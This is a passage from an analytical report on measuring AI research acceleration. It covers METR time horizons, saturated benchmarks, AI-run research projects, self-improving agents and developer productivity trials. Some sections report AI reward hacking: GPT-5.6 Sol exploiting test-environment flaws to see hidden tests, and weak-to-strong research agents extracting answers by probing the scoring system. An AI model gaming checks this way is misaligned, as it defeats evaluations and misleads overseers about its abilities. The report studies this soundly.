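where t is how long the task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. At t = h the fraction t/h is 1, so p is one half whatever the value of b. Take a model with h = 4 hours and b = 1. Its predicted success rate is 80% on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on sixteen-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be under two and a half minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take a large number of very short tasks.

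A four-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a person, not how long the model works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

Retrying helps less than a 50% success rate suggests, because attempts at the same task are far from independent. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon and failed on every attempt at another third. Repeated attempts would therefore have solved about two thirds of these tasks, and only if there were a way to identify the successful attempt. If attempts were independent, with a 50% chance of success each, five of them would produce at least one success 97% of the time.

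### From seven months to four

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a 3.3-fold increase per year. By 2026 the usual figure was four months, or eightfold per year. These are some of METR's estimates:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
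| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

Part of the change in doubling time came from a change in the tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated models' time horizons (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024, mostly because horizon estimates went down for old models and up for recent ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

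Another part may come from the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks with a flexible curve and found that, among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.7, which would have made progress in those years look faster than it was.

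The easy stretch can't explain the growth after Sonnet 3.7, though, because that model was already past it. About a year later, Opus 4.6 had a horizon twelve times as long, which means the horizon doubled roughly every three months. At the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, the doubling time is about five months. If Sonnet 3.7's horizon was an hour and a half, as Anthropic puts it, the two doubling times become four months and six and a half. The faster trend is therefore probably real, but the data since early 2025 don't rule out something close to the old one.

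Errors in the human completion times affect METR's time horizons more than their growth trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the growth rate. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, and counting their failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The growth rate would change if METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

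### Why the old suite cannot measure the best models

To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. The expanded suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

With so few long tasks, a small difference in score can imply a large difference in horizon. Suppose one model has a 16-hour horizon and another has a 32-hour horizon, with b = 1 for both. By the formula, the first should solve 67% of eight-hour tasks and the second 80%. If all 31 long tasks took eight hours, that would be about 21 tasks against 25. The evidence for a doubling of the horizon, which represents four months or more of progress, would be a difference of four tasks, and the human times for these tasks are mostly guesses. One-hour tasks would separate the two models even less, with scores of 94% and 97%.

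Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the very wide interval around Opus 4.6's estimate to this. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally but still thought it was meaningful. In January she had expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By March she considered that forecast much too conservative. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

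Cheating is a separate problem, and longer tasks alone won't solve it. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. The model exploited flaws in the test environment, for example to get information about hidden tests. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how many cases METR caught and how it counted them. Exploiting loopholes in a scoring rule can make a model look good at research, or bad at it if every such run counts as a failure.

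In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks, and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is roughly the 40 hours at the optimistic end of Cotra's January range.

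The trend therefore continued on a suite that still includes tasks too hard for the models, which counts against its being an artefact of the old suite. The length of the horizon in hours is much less certain, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Few people will spend weeks on a task to provide a baseline. If those estimates were off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 in either direction, a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

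### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic has a test with no fixed maximum score, so models don't exhaust it as they would a fixed set of tasks. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites, runs and times the code, then tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

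In eleven months, Claude went from slightly below what a person achieves in a working day to far above it. Anthropic calls the 52-fold speed-up superhuman, which seems fair compared with a day of human work. Anthropic does not say how long a person would need to reach that speed-up, so the test does not show how Claude compares with a specialist who has several weeks.

The speed-up multiple is very weak evidence of how much a model could speed up real training. Anthropic itself warns against using it that way, because the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Code that wastes most of the chip's time can become dozens of times faster, but developers have already spent years tuning the code for their largest runs, so it has far less waste. Large runs also use thousands of chips that have to exchange data and sometimes fail, and training a small model avoids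 most of these problems.

The increase from 3-fold to 52-fold was a 17-fold gain in under a year. If that gain had carried over to real runs, it alone would have exceeded even the high estimates of algorithmic progress, which are about tenfold per year.

The comparison between models is more useful, since every model started from the same code. It shows a very large improvement in running quick, repeated experiments with a clear measure of success, which make up much of the engineering behind a new model.

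### Saturated benchmarks and their replacements

Models have saturated other tests of research skill besides the time-horizon suite. CORE-Bench measures whether a model can reproduce a paper's results by rerunning its code with the original data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. On SWE-bench, where a model must fix a real bug in an open-source program so that the program's tests pass, scores rose from the low single digits to saturation in two years. Benchmarks often saturate below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have incorrect reference answers.

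A saturated benchmark shows only that models can reach its top scores, which may take less skill than its name suggests. METR reported in March 2026 that software projects would not accept many of the changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. It had also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. Similarly, reproducing a paper's results from its code falls far short of coming up with the paper's idea, though a system that couldn't reproduce results would struggle to do research unaided.

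Evaluators have responded by using fewer, harder tasks. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to evaluate it for its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. One task was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another was Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which tests reasoning about conceptual arguments that people have rated.

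The speedrun resembles research more closely than most earlier tests do. Many people have competed in the public contest, so the easy improvements are well known. METR (2026) relied mainly on this task and on information from Anthropic when it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

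Because there are so few tasks, METR's verdicts now depend more on its own judgement and on what the developer tells it. For both system cards, METR drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. This is a reasonable way to get access, but outsiders can't repeat the assessment as they could rerun a public benchmark.

### Tasks without an automatic score

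Tasks with checkable answers are the best suited to reinforcement learning and the easiest to put in a benchmark. Benchmark scores may therefore overstate progress on the rest of research. To test this, METR included some tasks that require judgement in its November update.

In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers, who do similar work themselves, scored the designs. A bad design can look sensible. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

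Tests on ordinary work at a research organisation give a similar result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Work below this demanding standard can still save an employee a lot of time, but a self-improvement loop without people would need models that meet it.

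In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's tasks to estimate the 80% horizon on real work. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The corresponding estimates derived from METR's chart are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates would imply.

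The direction of this finding is credible, since OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. The factor of 33 is weaker evidence. Naam converted his benchmark figures from the capability index, so any error in the conversion affects them too. The task times also aren't directly comparable, because METR's are for newcomers, and someone who knows a codebase might finish in 16 minutes what would take a newcomer several hours. Employees who trust a model more may also give it harder and vaguer tasks, which would hold down its measured success even as it improved.

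This disagreement matters for the short-path argument. If skill at checkable tasks carries over to the rest of research after a delay, the exponential trend in time horizons roughly indicates when AI could do most of the research. If it carries over only weakly, models could reach time horizons of months and still depend on people to decide what to build and judge whether it worked.

The evaluation-design task offers some support for the first view. METR rated the models of a year ago "clearly below the bar", and it now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The new rating is hard to reconcile fully with the report that none of the designs was useful, but both descriptions put the best model near the minimum that METR would accept. Models have clearly improved at this kind of judgement, but it is unclear how fast, because METR has only a few such tasks and two ratings a year apart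 are too few to fit a trend.

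## Research projects carried out mostly by AI

In the projects below, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, as they do for a benchmark, but AI proposed the ideas, designed the experiments and decided what to try next, often for days at a time. Each project is a single case, and developers are more likely to publish the ones that worked. For recursive self-improvement (RSI), it also matters whether the system that did the next round of work inherited the improvement and did better as a result.

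### A weak model supervising a stronger one

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, namely how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. People may one day face the same problem when they supervise models more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a student with four billion. The teacher judged which of two chatbot answers was better, often wrongly, and the student learned from those judgements. The score was the performance gap recovered:

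PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is a test score, and the ceiling is the score the same student gets when trained on correct answers. With a teacher score of 60%, a student score of 75% and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. They worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, and they shared findings and code. The agents tended to test an idea with a quick, cheap experiment before starting a full training run, and some succeeded with approaches the researchers had expected to fail.

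The comparison somewhat favors the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They also tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. And the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test. The methods' performance on other data is a fairer measure. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. So the agents found at least one method that worked beyond the data they developed it on.

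It is less clear whether the agents' work helps with production models. Anthropic tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78, well short of the best. They suspect they extracted the base model's preferences too crudely. One failed attempt with a lesser method is weak evidence that such research can't transfer to production models, but there is no evidence yet that it does.

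People chose the problem because it had a single objective measure of success. They also built the datasets, the scoring system and the starting code, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did worse, reaching a little under three times the human score. They also did worse when given a detailed workflow.

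The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also recovered correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not predicted any of this, and they disqualified the entries they caught.

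Anthropic later wrote that people's only meaningful role was setting the direction. That seems to give the agents too much credit, because the result would have been worthless without a test that people kept defending. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in this kind of research to move from having ideas to designing evaluations, a task at which METR found the best models only borderline capable.

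Nothing from the project improved the next agents. A general method for learning from weak supervision could do so by helping to train models to judge research that has no automatic score. Anthropic gives this as a reason for choosing the problem.

### Savings in Google's own computing

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on the company's Gemini models, has contributed directly to model development. Gemini proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and a database keeps a varied set of good programs as starting points for further changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It also found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made that piece of code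 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

Amdahl's law explains the gap between the 23% speedup and the 1% saving. Code that runs 23% faster takes 19% less time, so it must have accounted for about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that 5%. If software efficiency triples every year, as in the growth models above, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress.

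Gemini benefited from this improvement, and AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this was technically a feedback loop. But the improvement only made the next Gemini slightly cheaper to train and didn't make it better at finding further improvements. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say each round of the loop takes months. The engineers probably gained more from the time saved, because AlphaEvolve cut the work of tuning this code from months to days.

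A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. The system took two days to find rules for managing fast temporary memory, work that would previously have taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's gain was much larger than Google's, probably because specialists had already spent years tuning Gemini's training code. Google DeepMind gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, where a strengthening loop would be most visible.

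AlphaEvolve also needs a fair amount of human work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. In a typical project, the researchers first designed the environment and did a small trial run. They then worked out why results on fresh data lagged behind the score being optimised, launched a larger run and fixed the computing bottlenecks it exposed.

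Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, is a much simpler version of the same idea. An AI agent repeatedly edited a 630-line program for training a small language model, ran it for a fixed time and kept the changes that helped. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. *Auto-research* (adlrocha) reports that training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, but that some gains from one session did not reappear in the next. This is a common problem when hundreds of experiments are judged by one score, because some score well by chance.

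Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for good model designs and settings that companies have used for years. He replied that older systems were far weaker, since his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. He seems to be right that his method is more powerful, but the agent did not improve itself. Kahn points out that it was tuning a different and much smaller model, so it was no better at research afterwards.

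Karpathy expects every leading developer to run swarms of such agents on small models and promote the best ideas to larger ones. The transfer he observed between two models is mildly encouraging, but both were small. His agent also kept only about 3% of its changes. That rate is workable when an experiment takes four minutes, but if each one took a day, the same search would take almost two years on one machine.

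### Systems that rewrite their own tools or weights

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) counts a system as recursively self-improving only if a change it keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. Autoresearch does not meet this criterion, and AlphaEvolve mostly does not, because their rules for proposing and judging changes stay the same. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Each system in a sequence must help produce a successor that needs less work to make a comparable further improvement, or makes a larger improvement with the same resources.

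Most systems described as self-improving leave the model's weights (its parameters) unchanged and rewrite its harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. In STOP, an early example from 2024, a program that improves other programs receives its own code as input. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. The same loop can therefore improve or degrade a system depending on the model it uses, so older failures are little evidence of what a current model would do.

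In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent edits its own code to create descendants, tests them on coding benchmarks and keeps an archive of agents to build on. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) adds comparisons between lineages, so an agent can learn from how another handled the same task. Both produce better coding agents, but an agent that writes good code may not produce the best descendants.

*Hyperagents* (2026) tests this second ability directly. Its agents can edit the procedure by which they make improvements. After a period of self-modification, the researchers froze that procedure, moved it to a new field and gave it 50 rounds to produce better agents. Agents from the original Darwin Gödel Machine achieved almost nothing in this test, while the hyperagents made substantial gains. Hyperagents that had not modified themselves had a median score of zero, so the skill must have come from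 the earlier self-modification. This is good evidence that a system can inherit an improved ability to improve, though only over a short chain of improvements and with the underlying model unchanged.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a stricter test, which was inconclusive. A research agent first went through 50 steps of self-improvement. The researchers then had the improved agent and the original human-written one each run another 50 steps from the same starting point, three times each. They call this an ignition test, because progress can only accelerate if the new agent is better than the old one at running the self-improvement loop. The results varied so much between runs that the researchers do not claim either agent was better, only that the improved agent showed no obvious loss of ability. With three runs per agent, the test could have missed a moderate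 gain or loss.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) raises another problem with the design. The two agents soon reach different states, so even a clear win by the later agent would not show that it makes better improvements from the same state.

Other systems change the model's weights. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a loop that finds a gap in a model's abilities, produces training examples to fill it, retrains the model and tests it again. The examples and a record of past experiments carry over to the next round. Progress stalls when the tests no longer provide useful information, so the loop then changes what it measures. The model keeps the abilities it gains, but that alone does not make each round more productive than the last.

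The Chinese developer MiniMax has gone furthest in using such a loop in ordinary model development. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), its M2.7 model does 30–50% of the daily work of improving the model, using a harness that an internal version of M2.7 wrote. The model also upgraded a harness of this kind by itself, which raised scores on the company's own tests by 30%. Researchers still set the goals, review the results and decide what to do next. Later work inherits the better tools, but MiniMax has not published a comparison of development speed before and after, so the effect on the next round is unknown.

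### What AI can do where answers are checkable

AI has moved well beyond tuning code to finding new results in mathematics. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that its system worked on over 50 open problems, matching the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beating it in 20%. The system also found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first such improvement in 56 years. Most of the problems involved searching for better mathematical constructions, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically had to supply the program that scored them. Mathematicians including Terence Tao suggested most of the problems and advised on how to state them.

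Google DeepMind reported that by May 2026 AlphaEvolve had also helped Tao and other mathematicians solve some of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. Tao said that such tools let mathematicians quickly test a possible inequality for counterexamples, which improves their intuition and makes proofs easier to find. AI worked alongside people on these problems, but the multiplication result alone shows that it can find things that specialists missed for decades. This somewhat weakens the argument that people will keep doing AI research because it sometimes needs a creative leap, though finding a better construction is a smaller step than developing a new theory.

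These mathematical results are good evidence that AI can find new ideas, but much weaker evidence about how fast AI research can go, because limited chips restrict how many ideas a company can confirm. People chose the mathematical questions, and everyone agrees on what would count as an answer. A reader or a computer can check a proof step by step, and a correct proof stays correct. A new training method, however, might work on a small model and fail on a large one, as may have happened with Claude Sonnet 4, and finding out requires a training run.

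### Whether research taste can hold the process back

In all these projects, people chose the goal and decided how to measure success. The research-taste objection is that these choices matter most, so AI could take over nearly everything else and still be unable to drive progress alone.

Anthropic tested one part of research taste, the choice of what to do next. It used real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It selected 129 moments when the researcher took a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It rated the model's step better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)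 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview (April 2026).

The test used only moments when Anthropic's researchers had gone wrong, so the result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If these rates held generally, a model would beat the researcher half the time only if the researcher went wrong in about two thirds of decisions. If the researcher went wrong in a fifth of them, the model would win about 29% of the time.

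Anthropic ran the second set to check for bias, and the low score shows that the judge did not simply favour AI. But the judge knew which human choices had worked out, which could have raised the models' score on the detours and lowered it on the strong moves. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions to see whether they worked. The improvement between models is more informative because each model faced the same moments. With 129 moments, a rise from 51% to 64% is about twice the standard error, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

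There is also evidence that developers can train this kind of judgement directly. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to propose changes to how small language models are built and trained. They estimated that testing every proposal during training could take 25,600 training runs and cost over $16 million. Instead, they had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol predict the results from records of real experiments. They periodically ran the proposals it rated highest to correct its predictions, which took only 200 real runs.

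On new tasks with standard language models, the trained model's proposals produced an average gain almost three times that of GPT-6 Sol's, even when GPT-6 Sol had access to 300 experimental records. The trained model won only 52% of direct comparisons, so the difference came from larger wins rather than more frequent ones. About 39% of its proposals made the target model worse, down from 70% before training.

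The experiment also shows why judgement cannot fully replace the chips used to run experiments. When Lin and colleagues stopped adding real results, the predictor's accuracy at ranking pairs of proposals fell from 72% to 37%, worse than guessing, because the model had learned to make proposals that the predictor overrated. Running real experiments regularly kept the accuracy above 60%. The trained model improved other, smaller models rather than itself, and the researchers tested single proposals, not whole research projects.

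Another reply to the objection is that quantity can make up for taste. Wen and colleagues wonder whether their problem required taste or just a variety of ideas, since an elegant approach can lose to a simple one. Their results partly support the idea that variety was enough, because a short, easily written list of vague directions kept the agents from converging on similar ideas. However, trying many ideas was practical because each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. Taste matters more when experiments are expensive, and the experiments that bear most directly on frontier models are the most expensive.

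Anthropic's main reply, that most progress is incremental, is a convincing argument that AI could speed up research a great deal without exceptional taste, but a less convincing argument for full RSI. Anthropic says that ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. AI that was good only at incremental work would exhaust each such idea sooner and then have to wait for people to find the next one. Progress would come in bursts, like the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe. To keep going without people, AI would also have to find those larger ideas and judge which ones deserve a large share of the company's chips. The mathematical results make it somewhat more plausible that AI could find such ideas, but none of these projects tested whether it could make that judgement.

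## Productivity experiments and staff estimates

People still direct the research at AI companies, so how much AI speeds up that research depends on how much more those people get done with it. This uplift is hard to measure because nobody can observe how long a finished piece of work would have taken without AI.

A randomised experiment can measure how AI affects the time tasks take, because which tasks get AI is chosen at random. With enough tasks, those done with AI and those done without it are equally hard on average, so any remaining difference in time comes from AI. Without randomisation, comparing the two groups of tasks does not isolate AI's effect, because people use AI where they expect it to help. Comparing keen users with reluctant ones doesn't isolate it either, since the keen ones may have been faster anyway.

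### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites two early experiments that measured speed-ups from AI of 56% and 21%, but on tasks the experimenters had made up, such as writing a very basic web server. Studies of real work found 14–51% more output, counted in lines of code or submitted changes. AI can raise those counts without getting more done, by writing longer code or splitting one change into several.

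Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers listed real bugs and features they planned to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. One task was to fix a sentence-splitting program that broke "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into three pieces. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it. The coin flip ruled out AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

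Over 246 tasks averaging two hours, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, an uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off than the developers. Economists predicted a 39% cut and machine learning researchers predicted 38%. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take long, so their mistake was specifically about AI.

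The slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is more robust, because even if AI had added only 2% to their time, they would have been wrong by 22 percentage points.

Several features of the trial made it hard for AI to help. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. A good change required much knowledge that nobody had written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Inexperience with the tools explains less of the slowdown, since developers who had already used the main tool, the code editor Cursor, slowed down by a similar amount. Becker and colleagues warned that AI could still speed up work on small or unfamiliar projects.

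The result is now dated because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. The trial is still useful, mainly because it provides both the developers' own estimates of their uplift and measurements of it.

### The follow-up and the developers who would not work without AI

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports on a second trial, which METR began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

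| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| 10 of them, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new ones, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time, and 25% for the developer who gained most. All of these figures are far below the multiples that AI companies report.

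However, the trial lacked the developers and tasks likely to show the largest gains. METR (2026) found that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without it and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, an uplift of 1.9. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the trial will show no effect.

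Other problems also weakened the design. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while their agents ran, so the hours they recorded for a task were hard to interpret.

METR considers the estimates a likely lower bound on the true speed-up for these developers. It also notes that selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. In its progress report, METR concluded that the newer models materially speed up developers' work. The direction seems right, but the trial cannot distinguish a 1.2x speed-up from a 2x one.

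### Ways to measure uplift when everyone uses AI

Randomising developers instead of tasks would stop them from picking tasks to suit the trial, but even more people would refuse to take part if they risked losing AI for all their work. In its November pilot, METR avoided refusals by giving everyone AI and randomly assigning each person either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 for work on a fine-tuning script. People using Fable 5 were 1.8 times as fast as those using Opus 4.6.

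The pilot is the closest thing yet to a randomised trial on AI research, but its task had a fixed goal and an automatic measure of success, which suits AI well. It also doesn't show the overall uplift, because nobody measured how much faster people work with Opus 4.6 than unaided. If Opus 4.6 makes them twice as fast at this task, Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast. Comparing each new model with the one before it could still track how uplift grows without anyone having to work unaided.

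Another approach uses records of ordinary work. METR (2026) used 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but they cover only the work that people gave to Claude Code. If AI does half of someone's former work 13 times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the whole job goes only 1.9 times as fast.

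Anthropic has also followed its own employees over time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so hiring better people can't explain all of the gain. Timing could still explain part of it, because nobody assigned the tools at random and people may adopt one when they start a project that suits it.

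Wilmers and colleagues also show that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents write. People's attention now limits how much of this output they can use, so doubling the output would not double the useful work.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a productivity gain of 20%.

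Later polls produced much higher numbers. A forum post by wunan quotes the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, in which power users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Mythos Preview, asking them to compare their output with what they would have produced without any AI model on "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". The median answer was about 4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a figure of about 12 from Slack polls.

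| Period | Respondents | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024, recalled a year later | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.2 (mean) |
| August 2025 | The same 132 | 1.5 (mean) |
| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 people | 2 (median), over 3 (mean) |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff | About 4 (median) |
| Autumn 2026 | Staff polled on Slack | About 12 |

Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was somewhat below 4, partly because many people may not have thought carefully about the question. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

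Technical workers elsewhere report smaller gains. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. One question asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. Depending on the question, the median respondent estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. The median estimate for speed was a factor of 3.

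### How the biases move the numbers

People may misjudge how long the work would have taken without AI. In the 2025 trial, developers believed AI had cut their time to 80% of what it would have been, when it had raised it to 119%. They overstated their uplift by a factor of 1.19/0.80, or about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error in August 2025, their reported uplift of 1.5 would shrink to 1.0, meaning no gain. The same correction would turn the 4 reported in March into 2.7, and the 12 reported in the autumn into 8.

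Anthropic argued in response to the trial that its staff had learned which tasks to delegate, which METR's study did not account for. This is a fair point about skill, but the developers in the trial could also choose not to use AI. In the recordings that METR checked, they did so on 16% of the tasks where AI was allowed. A better reason to doubt the correction is that it comes from a small effect. Someone who now finishes a week's work in a day may misjudge how much faster they have become, but is unlikely to be wrong that they are faster.

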